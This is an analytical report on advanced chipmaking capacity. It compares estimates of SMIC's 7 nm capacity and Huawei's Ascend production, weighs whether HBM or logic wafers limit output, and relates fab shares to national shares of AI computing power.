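The forecast American share for 2030 rose by six points in nine months. Part of the rise could reflect a different cut-off, since neither forecast comes with a definition of "advanced", but TSMC also sped up its expansion in Arizona during this period. These shares are by location. TrendForce expected TSMC and Samsung to own more than half of the American capacity in 2027, so much of the shift from Taiwan to the United States would disappear if capacity were counted by the owner's headquarters.

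Varadarajan and colleagues reach a similar figure with a different method. They forecast that the United States will make nearly 30% of logic chips newer than 10 nm by 2032, while Europe and Japan together make about 12%. Their European figure is probably too high, because they counted Intel's planned fab in Magdeburg, which the company has since pulled back from. They expect the US raw share to rise only from 10% to 14%, even though the country attracts 28% of world investment in fabs. Advanced fabs cost far more per wafer, so spending on them adds little to a country's raw share.

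The highest forecast is from Joe Stockunas, SEMI's president for the Americas, who says the United States could have 40% of the world's most advanced capacity by the late 2030s (UDN, *SEMI美洲總裁：美最先進半導體占比至2030年代末上看4成*, October 2026 interview). This depends on new fabs in Texas, including one planned by Tesla and SpaceX and one that TSMC is considering.

### China's capacity at 7 nm and below

SMIC doesn't publish its 7 nm capacity, and outside estimates differ by more than a factor of two.

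| Estimate | Date it refers to | Wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| Nikkei's sources | February 2026 | under 20,000 |
| SemiAnalysis, SMIC only | end of 2025 | 45,000 |
| SemiAnalysis, SMIC only | 2026 | 60,000 |
| SemiAnalysis, SMIC only | 2027 | 80,000 |

The low estimate comes from unnamed sources quoted by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei and cited in Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026). The others come from *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They call their figures conservative and leave out fabs that Huawei is building for itself.

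#### Why the estimates differ

The gap most likely arises because the two sources measure different things. Reuters describes Nikkei's figure as output, while SemiAnalysis estimates capacity. SMIC as a whole was running close to full capacity, so if its 7 nm lines were equally busy, idle lines can't explain much of the gap. Yield could explain it if Nikkei's sources were counting the equivalent number of defect-free wafers. At 95% utilisation and a 47% yield, a capacity of 45,000 wafers gives about as many working chips as 20,000 defect-free wafers. Patel and colleagues describe SMIC's 7 nm yields as poor, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't confirm it, and counts of wafer output don't usually deduct bad chips.

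Equipment that SMIC owns but can't yet use may account for another part of the gap. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* quotes Zhao Haijun, SMIC's co-chief executive, telling investors that the company had bought some key machines early but might not yet have the supporting equipment. He said these machines might not form production lines in 2026. An estimate based on equipment purchases could therefore overstate current capacity but be about right for a later year.

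The ratio of 45,000 to 20,000 is exactly 2.25, which could mean that wafer sizes were mixed up. The ratio is probably a coincidence, since estimates of advanced capacity normally count 300 mm wafers.

The sources also have different incentives and methods. Nikkei cites anonymous people, and its figure covers the vague category of "relatively advanced chips". SemiAnalysis argues for stricter export controls, and a high estimate of Chinese capacity supports that case, although the same analysis concludes that existing controls have limited China's production of AI chips.

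An estimate from the bank UBS seems to fall between the two, but its meaning is unclear. Tom's Hardware interprets it as total Chinese capacity of 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month in 2025 at 28/22 nm and below. But the UBS note it quotes refers to a "capacity expansion" of 30,000 to 50,000 wafers in 2025 and 50,000 to 60,000 or more in 2026. If these are yearly additions, they add up to 80,000 to 110,000 over two years, which fits better with the target UBS mentions of 150,000 to 160,000 by the end of 2027. If they are totals, China would have to add about 100,000 wafers a month in 2027 alone to reach that target.

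#### Evidence from SMIC's expansion and revenue

SMIC's published totals limit how fast its 7 nm capacity can have grown. According to Zhao, the company expected to add about 40,000 wafers a month of 300 mm capacity in 2026, across all its nodes. AnySilicon gives SMIC's total as 1.078 million 200 mm equivalents in the first quarter and 1.097 million in the second, and SMIC reported 1.116 million for the third. That increase equals about 17,000 wafers of 300 mm. SemiAnalysis forecasts 15,000 more wafers at 7 nm and below during 2026, which would take up more than a third of the planned expansion.

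The Financial Times has reported a faster plan, which TrendForce summarises as a doubling of SMIC's 7 nm capacity in 2026, alongside new fabs dedicated to Huawei's AI chips. This plan fits a starting capacity of 20,000 wafers better than one of 45,000. Doubling from 20,000 would use half of the 40,000 wafers of capacity SMIC planned to add, while doubling from 45,000 would exceed the entire planned addition unless SMIC converted older lines or left some advanced capacity out of its published total.

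SMIC's revenue is also evidence for a lower figure, though not conclusive. The company had revenue of $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and The Standard reports that 95.9% came from wafers. CSET's model estimated that TSMC charged $9,346 for a 7 nm wafer in 2020. If SMIC charged the same, selling 45,000 of these wafers a month would have brought in $1.26 billion over the quarter, or 41% of its wafer revenue. Its other wafers would have sold for an average of about $1,480 each, in 300 mm equivalents. If SMIC sold only 20,000 a month, 7 nm wafers would have brought in 18% of its wafer revenue, and the others would have sold for an average of $1,940.

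A narrower check uses phone chips, which made up only 14.3% of SMIC's revenue that quarter, or about $450 million. At the same assumed price, this would pay for no more than about 16,000 wafers a month, even if SMIC made no phone chips on older nodes. Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that SMIC gave relatively little capacity to Huawei's AI chips because phone processors made more business sense. If phone processors still took at least half of SMIC's 7 nm output a year later, that output would be at most about 32,000 wafers a month. But SMIC may have moved capacity to AI chips since then, and at half the assumed price the limit would double.

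Growth in SMIC's AI-related sales is weaker evidence of 7 nm production than it might seem. According to Global Times, Zhao attributed the strong third quarter to demand for power-control chips, specialty memory and controllers. Fabs generally make such chips on older nodes. In July 2026, *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) still described SMIC's 7 nm capacity as a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than design ability.

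SMIC's 7 nm output in early 2026 was probably closer to 20,000 wafers a month than to 45,000, but its installed equipment may have been able to produce considerably more.

#### Capacity outside SMIC

China's total also depends on companies new to advanced chipmaking. heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* reports that Hua Hong can now make 7 nm-class chips and expects to reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. Tom's Hardware adds that two firms linked to Huawei, PengXinWei and Dongguan Guangmao, are building pilot lines, including some for nodes below 10 nm.

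Huawei's own fabs are the largest unknown. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022. Under the CSET cost model and the earlier range for equipment's share of a fab's cost, that sum would buy enough equipment to make 53,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at 7 nm. This is an upper limit for that year's purchases rather than a forecast, because Huawei also buys machines for older nodes and takes some apart to copy them. A fab may also need years to start making working chips with new equipment.

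#### China's share of the world's most advanced capacity

Converting these estimates into shares requires a world total. SMM's *Semiconductor capacity will exceed 10 million wafers by 2028* reports SEMI's forecast that capacity at 7 nm and below will grow from 850,000 wafers a month in 2024 to 1.4 million in 2028. At a constant annual growth rate, the total would be about 960,000 in 2025, 1.09 million in 2026 and 1.24 million in 2027.

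| Estimate or target | Wafers a month | China's share at 7 nm and below |
|---|---|---|
| Nikkei, early 2026 | under 20,000 | about 2% or less |
| SemiAnalysis, end of 2025 | 45,000 | 4.7% |
| SemiAnalysis, 2026 | 60,000 | 5.5% |
| SemiAnalysis, 2027 | 80,000 | 6.5% |
| Chinese target, 2027 or 2028 | 100,000 | 7% to 8% |

Weighting these cut-off shares by density would lower them, because other countries make many of their wafers at 5 nm and below. In the CSET model, a 5 nm wafer carries 1.8 times as many transistors as a 7 nm one. If half of world capacity in this group were at 7 nm and half at 5 nm, China's share would fall from 4.7% to 3.4%.

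The disagreement over 7 nm has a smaller effect on China's share of all advanced logic. China's quality-adjusted share in September 2025 is 4.5% if it had 20,000 wafers a month at 7 nm, and 5.7% if it had 45,000. The unweighted share is 11%. The calculation starts from the OECD's figure for logic below 20 nm in China, 0.39 million wafers in 200 mm equivalents, or about 173,000 wafers of 300 mm. It assumes that this total includes SMIC's 7 nm wafers and that the rest are at 16 nm. It also uses SEMI's world total for 7 nm and below, the same even split between 7 and 5 nm, and the CSET densities.

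The 173,000 figure may be too high because it counts the full capacity of mixed fabs. If the true figure were 100,000, the weighted share would be 3.0% or 4.2%, so 3% to 6% is a reasonable estimate by location. The share by headquarters would be lower because TSMC owns a 16 nm fab in China.

#### China's targets

Nikkei's sources say China aims to reach 100,000 wafers a month within one to two years, five times the output they reported for early 2026. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) notes that only some of the sources mentioned a more ambitious goal of another 500,000 wafers of capacity by 2030. If China reached both targets and other countries expanded as SEMI expects, it would have roughly a quarter to a third of world capacity at 7 nm and below, far more than in 2025. Its weighted share would be lower unless it also moved to denser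 nodes.

SMIC can't reach 100,000 wafers by the end of 2026 from a base of 20,000, because it would have only 60,000 even if all of the 40,000 it planned to add were at 7 nm. From a base of 45,000, it would have 85,000 on the same assumption, but Zhao's remarks suggest that much of the new capacity will be for older nodes. Hua Hong's several thousand wafers would make little difference, so the target depends on rapid growth in 2027 and on Huawei's fabs.

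Money is probably not the main obstacle to this expansion. CSET's cost model implies that building capacity for 500,000 wafers a month at 7 nm would cost about $86 billion. The Federal Reserve puts spending on chipmaking equipment and fab construction in China at $49 billion in 2023. Even if the true cost is twice the model's figure, less than four years of spending at that rate would cover it.

Buying complete sets of equipment is harder. In late 2023, China's imports of chipmaking equipment from the Netherlands reached more than 2.5 times their previous peak, as companies stocked up around the introduction of new controls. Patel and colleagues argue that gaps between American, Japanese and Dutch rules have allowed Chinese firms to keep buying, and that some DUV machines still on sale to China can make 7 nm chips. But a shortage of one type of machine can leave the rest of a production line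 idle, as Zhao described at SMIC.

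## From fab capacity to AI chips

Turning wafer capacity into AI chips takes several steps, and each one can change a comparison between countries by a factor of two or more. The first step gives sets of logic dies:

Sets of logic dies = wafers allotted to AI × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip

Each chip also needs memory and a slot on a packaging line, so the scarcest of the three determines how many chips a country can finish:

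Finished chips = smallest of (sets of logic dies, sets of memory, packaging slots) × packaging yield

Computing power = finished chips × performance per chip

Weighting wafers can't replace the middle step, because extra logic dies add no finished chips when memory or packaging runs short.

Epoch AI measures a chip's performance in H100-equivalents, named after a chip that Nvidia began shipping in 2022. For most chips, this is the peak speed with 8-bit numbers divided by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations a second. The measure leaves out memory speed, software and the network between chips. Epoch AI thinks it overstates the performance of Huawei's chips, because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's.

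### Huawei's output in 2026

Huawei's Ascend series has the largest market share of any Chinese-designed AI chip. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, together equivalent to 880,000 H100s. The last two columns below are calculated from Epoch AI's figures.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents per chip | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
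| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 0.51 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM | 430,000 | 0.79 | 339,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.51 | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |

The 950PR is designed for processing a user's request before the AI model starts to answer, which needs a lot of arithmetic but less memory speed. The 950DT has faster memory and is meant for training models and generating answers. Both carry the same two logic dies of about 400 mm² each, which SMIC makes on its N+3 process. The 1.07 million 950-series chips therefore need 2.14 million good dies.

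A standard approximation for the number of whole dies on a wafer subtracts the partial dies at the rim:

Dies per wafer ≈ π(d ÷ 2)² ÷ A − πd ÷ √(2A)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and A the area of a die. For a 300 mm wafer and a 400 mm² die, the formula gives 176.7 − 33.3, or about 143 dies. About 43 of them work at a yield of 30%, and about 72 at 50%. Huawei would then need between 2,500 and 4,200 wafers a month, averaged over a year. That is 12% to 21% of SMIC's 7 nm capacity if the total is 20,000 wafers a month, as Nikkei's sources suggest, or 6% to 9% if it is 45,000, as SemiAnalysis estimates.

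The capacity estimates for around the start of 2026 are the right ones to use here because chips take months to make. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend chip takes about eight months to make from the start of its wafer, compared with around three months for chips on similar nodes at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Most chips finished in 2026 therefore began as wafers between May 2025 and April 2026. Capacity that SMIC adds in the second half of 2026 will mostly contribute to output in 2027.

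Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips is partly based on Huawei's plans. The 750,000 for the 950PR is Huawei's reported target, and the Wall Street Journal figure that Epoch AI cites to support its total is the number Huawei expects to ship. Expected revenue provides a rough check on the estimate. Huawei expected about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, based on orders it had received by May. At the start of the year, a 950PR sold for about 60,000 yuan (roughly $9,000) and a 910C for about 90,000 yuan ($13,400), according to Mint's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*. At those prices, Epoch AI's numbers for these two chips would bring in $12.5 billion, before any sales of the 950DT, so the estimate may be somewhat high. But large customers may pay less than the quoted prices, and Huawei doesn't plan to release the 950DT until the fourth quarter,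 so much of the revenue from that chip could fall in 2027.

### Yield and die size

Published yields for SMIC's 7 nm processes range from 20% to 50%, and the evidence for all of them is weak. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's Breakthrough 7nm Chips Projected at 50% Yield* reports an estimate of about 50% from a Nomura analyst, made before Huawei returned to making its own phone processors in 2023. A later report gave 20% for the Ascend 910B, but Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* questions that figure because production at that yield would make no financial sense. Tom's Hardware also reports a yield of about 20% for chips from Cambricon, Huawei's main Chinese rival in AI chips.

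A yield figure means little without the size of the die. Defects fall on a wafer more or less at random, so a larger die is more likely to contain one. If defects are independent of each other, the relationship is:

Yield = e^(−defect density × die area)

Epoch AI illustrates this with Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone processor, which has a 137 mm² die. If 70% of these dies work, the defect density is about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. The table applies the same density to larger dies.

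| Die | Area | Dies per 300 mm wafer | Yield | Good dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 | 137 mm² | 459 | 70% | 321 |
| Ascend 950 | 400 mm² | 143 | 35% | 50 |
| Ascend 910C | 665 mm² | 80 | 18% | 14 |
| Very large AI die | 800 mm² | 65 | 12% | 8 |

The 70% is an assumption, so the 35% for the Ascend 950 is only illustrative, although it falls within the range used above. The same process could yield 50% for phone chips and 20% for AI chips. Actual yields can be higher than the formula gives because designers can switch off the faulty part of a die and sell the rest as a slower product.

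The table also helps explain why Huawei made its newest dies smaller. A 910C is more powerful on paper than a 950 (0.79 H100-equivalents against 0.51), but at this defect density, a wafer provides dies for 25 chips of the 950 series and only seven 910Cs. So the wafer of 950s has more than twice the total computing power. Epoch AI considers yield the likely reason for the change, and TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) suggests that smaller dies joined by advanced packaging could give Chinese companies reasonable yields and large volumes.

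### Other uses of the same wafers

The Ascend 950 is one of several products that compete for SMIC's 7 nm wafers. The next table estimates how many wafers three of them need. The estimates assume that 20% of Ascend chips fail during packaging, the rate Epoch AI uses for earlier Ascend chips. The size of Cambricon's dies and the number of phones are also assumptions. Epoch AI says only that Huawei ships tens of millions of phones.

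| Product | Assumptions for 2026 | Wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950 series | 1.07 million chips, 35% die yield | 4,500 |
| Huawei phone processors | 30 million chips, one 140 mm² die each, 70% yield | 8,000 |
| Cambricon AI chips | Target of 500,000 chips, two 400 mm² dies each, 20% yield | 2,900 |
| Total | | 15,400 |

Phone processors are the largest item, even though each one is small. The total is about a third of capacity if capacity is 45,000 wafers a month, but more than three-quarters if it is 20,000. The total leaves out several other products. SMIC has many more customers for AI chips, and Huawei may need 7 nm wafers for server processors and network chips. The Ascend 950 also seems to have separate input and output dies, which would add to the total if SMIC makes them on an advanced node.

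The total also omits the Ascend 910C. If SMIC had to make new dies for all 430,000 of them, it would need about 6,300 more wafers a month at the yields above. That would raise the total to about 21,700, above the lower capacity estimate. Huawei probably needs fewer new dies than that, because it entered 2026 with some left over from earlier years.

A new source of wafers can matter more for a country's AI chip output than for its share of world capacity. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) write in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong at the government's direction. The several thousand wafers a month that heise reports for Hua Hong would add less than one percentage point to China's share of world capacity at 7 nm and below, but could be enough to make all of Huawei's Ascend 950s if Hua Hong matched SMIC's yields.

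### Limits from memory and packaging

China has a lot of memory capacity but makes very little HBM. CXMT, its largest DRAM maker, can process about 300,000 wafers a month in three fabs and had 9.5% of world DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026. But no Chinese company can yet make HBM in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (November 2026).

Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM depends on SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT will increase the wafers it starts for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets three-quarters of the resulting HBM, plus the much smaller output of another Chinese company, XMC, and that five months pass between starting a memory wafer and finishing an AI chip. If Epoch AI had assumed 30,000 wafers a month for the whole year and no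 delay, its estimate would have been about four times as high.

Evidence from November suggests even 240,000 may be too many. CXMT had sent samples of its HBM3E, a recent generation of HBM, to Chinese chip designers, and limited production was due by the end of the year. CXMT's reported yield was 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. If Huawei received no Chinese HBM in time for 2026 production, its output would fall to 1.26 million chips, or about 760,000 H100-equivalents.

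The number of chips that can be equipped also depends on how much memory each one uses. Epoch AI assumes that the first 950DTs have 96 gigabytes. If Huawei used the 144-gigabyte version, the same quantity of HBM would equip 160,000 chips instead of 240,000.

Foreign HBM still supports more of Huawei's production than Chinese HBM does. Patel and colleagues found that Chinese companies had obtained 13 million stacks, including seven million that Samsung shipped in the month between the announcement of American controls in December 2024 and their enforcement. Epoch AI estimates what remained of this stockpile at the start of 2026:

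| Step | Gigabytes of HBM |
|---|---|
| 13 million stacks of 16 gigabytes, 80% of them for Huawei | 166 million |
| Used for earlier Ascend chips, including packaging losses | 122 million |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 45 million |

The remaining HBM is enough for 350,000 910Cs with 128 gigabytes each, or 280,000 after packaging losses. HBM smuggled in 2025 raises this to the 430,000 in Epoch AI's estimate. The result depends heavily on Huawei's assumed share of the stockpile. If that share were 70% instead of 80%, the remaining HBM would be enough for only 150,000 chips after packaging losses. If it were 90%, there would be enough for 410,000. Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative because it infers the quantity from unusually high revenue at two distributors.

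Packaging can reduce output if a country has too few packaging lines or if too many chips fail on them. Failures at this stage are expensive because they waste good logic dies and memory, and they become more common as designers put more parts in each package. If each part has a 96% chance of being attached successfully, a 950DT with two logic dies and four memory stacks would have a packaging yield of 0.96⁶, or 78%. A 910C with two logic dies and eight memory stacks would have a yield of 0.96¹⁰, or 66%.

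Epoch AI considers packaging a relative strength for China, which has several large and experienced packaging companies. But Huawei's plans rely heavily on packaging. The company aims to quadruple performance per chip between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, while the change of process will probably increase transistor density by only about 20%. Most of the improvement would have to come from larger dies or more dies per package.

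### Whether memory or logic limits production

Patel et al. and Epoch AI conclude that HBM limits Huawei's production, while Liang and Li emphasise SMIC's 7 nm capacity. This disagreement matters when using a fab share because extra logic capacity produces more AI chips only if logic capacity is what limits production.

#### The case for memory

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that Huawei could make more than five million 910Cs in 2026 with unlimited HBM, but only about 300,000 with Chinese HBM alone. They noted that Chinese trade negotiators had asked the United States to relax its HBM controls, but had not asked for access to TSMC or for lithography machines. This suggests the Chinese government saw memory as the more urgent problem, though the negotiators may simply have asked for what they thought they could get.

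The forecast of five million depends on how many wafers SMIC can supply. Five million 910Cs need ten million good dies. At 60,000 wafers a month, SemiAnalysis's estimate of SMIC's total advanced capacity in 2026, the required yield is only 17%. At 20,000, it is 52%, which seems too high for such a large die. If Nikkei's sources are right about SMIC's capacity, the supply of logic dies would probably limit production to well below five million chips.

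Prices provide more recent evidence. By September 2026, Huawei had raised the indicated price of the 950DT to more than 250,000 yuan, 20% to 50% above its quotes of two months earlier. Mint quotes industry sources as saying that HBM on the grey market costs several times what buyers outside China pay. Huawei blames a global HBM shortage, according to *Huawei-Aktie*, an article on the German finance site finanzen.net. Sellers have a reason to blame suppliers for price rises, but Cambricon and two smaller companies raised their prices at about the same time, as one would expect if they all faced the same shortage.

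The price of the 950PR makes this evidence less clear. It rose by about a third between the start of the year and September, although Epoch AI thinks the chip contains no HBM. Higher prices for other kinds of memory could explain the increase, but so could strong demand or a shortage of logic dies.

#### The case for logic

Liang and Li describe 15 chip designers competing for SMIC's 7 nm capacity. They compare this constraint with design ability, not with HBM, so their claim doesn't directly contradict the argument that memory is the constraint. TrendForce warns that SMIC's limited advanced capacity could hold back Cambricon. TechInsights' *Geographical AI Compute Power* (2026) raises the possibility that China needs more 7 and 6 nm fabs just to meet forecast demand.

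This evidence shows that demand for 7 nm wafers exceeds supply, or soon will. It doesn't show that logic is scarcer than memory, because a country can have too little of both. Suppose Chinese companies want three million AI chips and have logic dies for two million and HBM for one million. Designers would complain about a lack of wafers, but more wafers wouldn't help them until they had more HBM.

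The 950PR is better evidence for the importance of logic. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei's target of 750,000 was expected to fall short of demand. If the chip contains no HBM, a shortage of HBM can't be the direct reason Huawei doesn't make more. The limit could be SMIC's wafers, but it could also be packaging, other memory or time. Demand rose sharply after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, and because production takes eight months, wafers started in response would become finished chips around the end of the year.

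The sources disagree on whether the 950PR uses HBM. Huawei calls the chip's memory a proprietary form of HBM, and Tom's Hardware also describes it as HBM. Epoch AI infers that it is closer to LPDDR, the low-power memory used in phones, because the chip has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C with the same memory capacity, and because a picture said to show the 950PR has memory modules too far from the logic dies for HBM. Supply estimates also support this inference, since 750,000 chips with 128 gigabytes each would need about four times as much HBM as Epoch AI expects Huawei to get from Chinese suppliers in 2026.

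#### What would settle the question

HBM probably limits production of the 950DT and the 910C, while some other factor limits the 950PR. Whether SMIC has spare capacity for more AI chips depends mainly on which estimate of its capacity is right. Based on the wafer table above, it has plenty to spare if it can make 45,000 wafers a month and little if it can make 20,000. Disagreement about the limiting factor therefore comes largely from disagreement about SMIC's capacity.

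Epoch AI's model can't resolve it, because the model assumes that HBM is the limit. A footnote explains that if logic or packaging ran out first, the estimates for production with Chinese HBM would be upper bounds. Four kinds of evidence would be more useful:

- Stocks of unused parts. Large numbers of finished logic dies waiting for memory would point to HBM as the limit, and unused HBM would point to logic or packaging.
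- The utilisation of SMIC's 7 nm lines. The company's overall figure covers mostly older nodes.
- A teardown of the 950PR, which would show what memory it uses.
- Huawei's output as CXMT makes more HBM. If production of the 950DT rises in proportion, memory was the limit. If it hardly rises, something else was.

### Foreign dies in Chinese chips

Until 2026, Huawei's chip output was a poor measure of China's fab capacity, because TSMC made many of the logic dies. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. They estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, most of them 910Bs with one die each, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs with two dies each. These chips needed between 2.0 and 2.2 million dies, or up to 2.8 million if 20% were lost in packaging. Huawei also used some dies from SMIC,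 but the TSMC dies alone could have supplied both years' shipments.

The size of the purchase is plausible. According to Epoch AI, Huawei spent about $500 million on TSMC's 7 nm wafers in 2024 through a shell company. At the price of $9,346 per wafer in CSET's cost model, this would buy about 53,000 wafers. With a yield of 67% on the 910C's die, which is reasonable for a mature TSMC process, those wafers would give 2.9 million good dies. Capacity statistics count the wafers as Taiwanese, even though they became Chinese AI chips.

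An analyst who estimated China's 2025 AI chip output from SMIC's capacity and yield could therefore have been badly wrong. Estimating SMIC's production from the number of chips would have been just as unreliable. Someone who assumed that SMIC had made all 805,000 Ascend chips would have greatly overestimated its advanced production.

Chinese chip output should depend more on Chinese fabs as the stockpiles run out. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to last up to nine more months, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up its stockpiled HBM in 2026. But TSMC may still help indirectly. Patel and colleagues believe Huawei gets its data centre processors and some of its network chips from TSMC through intermediaries, which would leave more of SMIC's capacity for AI chips. The Chinese phone makers Xiaomi and Oppo also use TSMC for their processors, which is legal.

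### Why transistor counts understate Nvidia's lead

SMIC's N+3 has a density of 113 million transistors per square millimetre, and TSMC's N3P, which Nvidia uses for its newest chips, has about 224 million. An N3P wafer would therefore count about twice as much as an N+3 wafer in a quality-adjusted share. Yet Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, about 26 times Huawei's 880,000. Even at the ends of the confidence intervals most favourable to Huawei, its output is only 6% of Nvidia's.

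The gap comes from both the number of chips and their performance:

| | Nvidia | Huawei | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in 2026 | 5.9 million | 1.5 million | 3.9 |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 3.9 | 0.59 | 6.6 |
| Total H100-equivalents | 23 million | 0.88 million | 26 |

Transistor density explains only part of the difference in performance. The next table compares the Ascend 950 with two Nvidia chips, the B300 and its successor Rubin, using peak speed with 4-bit numbers. It assumes that both Nvidia chips have two logic dies of about 850 mm² each, close to the largest a lithography machine can print. For the B300, it uses the density of TSMC's basic 5 nm process, about 138 million transistors per square millimetre.

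| Nvidia's advantage over the Ascend 950 | B300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Logic area per chip | 2.1 times | 2.1 times |
| Transistor density | 1.2 times | 2.0 times |
| Everything else | 2.6 times | 4.2 times |
| Peak speed | 6.75 times | 17.5 times |

"Everything else" includes the design of the arithmetic units, clock speed and power supply, as well as any errors in the assumed areas and densities. Even so, density is the smallest factor for both chips.

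Larger dies use more of each wafer, so a fairer test of a wafer weight is the computing power that one wafer provides. A 300 mm wafer holds about 60 dies of 850 mm², enough for 30 two-die Nvidia chips if every die works. At the average of 3.9 H100-equivalents per chip, that is about 118 H100-equivalents. A wafer of Ascend 950 dies, also with perfect yield, provides about 36. The TSMC wafer therefore provides 3.3 times the computing power at equal yields, and 6.5 times if TSMC's yield is twice as high. The transistor weight would be only 1.2 to 2.0, depending on which TSMC process Nvidia uses.

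This is compatible with the finding in *Defying Moore* that density exaggerates the benefit of a new node. That article keeps the chip's design fixed, while Nvidia's and Huawei's chips also differ in design and yield, which a density weight doesn't capture.

Density is also a poor guide to efficiency. Ahmad and Wagner measured N+3 at 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly above the 107.7 million of TSMC's older N6 process. SMIC achieves this by repeating DUV patterning steps more often, which makes production more complex and expensive. A transistor weight would put N+3 ahead of N6, although SMIC's process is less mature. The efficiency gap with the best current chips is much wider. On an integer test, a low-power Apple core is 20% faster than the main core of Huawei's Kirin 9030 and uses 1 watt instead of 4.5. Apple's design accounts for some of this difference and TSMC's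 newer process for the rest.

The factor of 26 compares two companies, Nvidia and Huawei, not two countries. TSMC makes Nvidia's logic dies, and South Korean and American companies supply the memory. TSMC also makes AI chips for other designers, and Huawei isn't the only Chinese producer.

The gap is far larger if Huawei has to rely on Chinese HBM. In that case, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce nearly 200 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026, because it has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Nvidia's advantage in total memory bandwidth, which matters more for some AI work, is smaller, at 71 times. Epoch AI expects Chinese HBM production to cut Nvidia's memory advantage to 11 times by 2028, but it also expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte to grow to 9 times, which would leave Nvidia with about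 100 times as much computing power. Huawei could respond by pairing more logic with each gigabyte of memory, but it would then need more of SMIC's wafers, which could make logic the limit.

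## From AI chips to training clusters

AI chips are valuable for their size, so freight adds little to their price. Nvidia's B300, for example, costs roughly $40,000, according to Epoch AI. Buyers can install the chips wherever there is power and permission to build. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country.

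### National shares of computing power

Epoch AI uses customs records and production estimates to work out where AI chips end up. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the computing power supplied since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China makes itself. The table compares these figures with the Federal Reserve's shares of all wafer capacity and the shares of logic capacity below 20 nm calculated earlier from OECD data.

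| Location | All wafer capacity, 2023 | Advanced logic capacity, 2025 | AI computing power supplied since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 9.2% | 24% | 72% |
| China | 25.8% | 11% | about 10% |
| Taiwan | 18.7% | 45% | at most 18% |

Taiwan's 18% is an upper limit, because it covers every country except the United States and China. China's shares of advanced logic and computing power are close only by coincidence, since much of its computing power comes from foreign chips. Counting chips instead of computing power would raise China's share to 18%, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that summarises Epoch AI's data. The average chip that went to China was therefore about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

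*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) counts clusters instead of deliveries. It uses public data on about 500 AI supercomputers, each on a single campus and with at least 1% of the performance of the leading system when it began operating. In March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the total performance and China 15%. The size of the gap depends on the unit. Measured by performance with 16-bit numbers, the American total was about five times China's. Measured in H100-equivalents, it was almost eight times China's, at 850,000 against 110,000. The H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a chip that can't use 8-bit numbers counts for half as much in H100-equivalents as it does in the 16-bit comparison.

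The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and it includes about half of Meta's systems but none of Apple's. Pilz and colleagues still consider the country shares broadly representative because they checked them against other data. They are less sure about changes over time. In the data, China's share rises from about 20% in 2019 to 40% in early 2022 before falling to 15%, and they can't tell whether the rise was real.

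A cluster's location doesn't determine who owns or uses it. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. That is close to the American share by location, but the two figures measure different things, because these companies also have data centres abroad and rent computing power to foreign customers.

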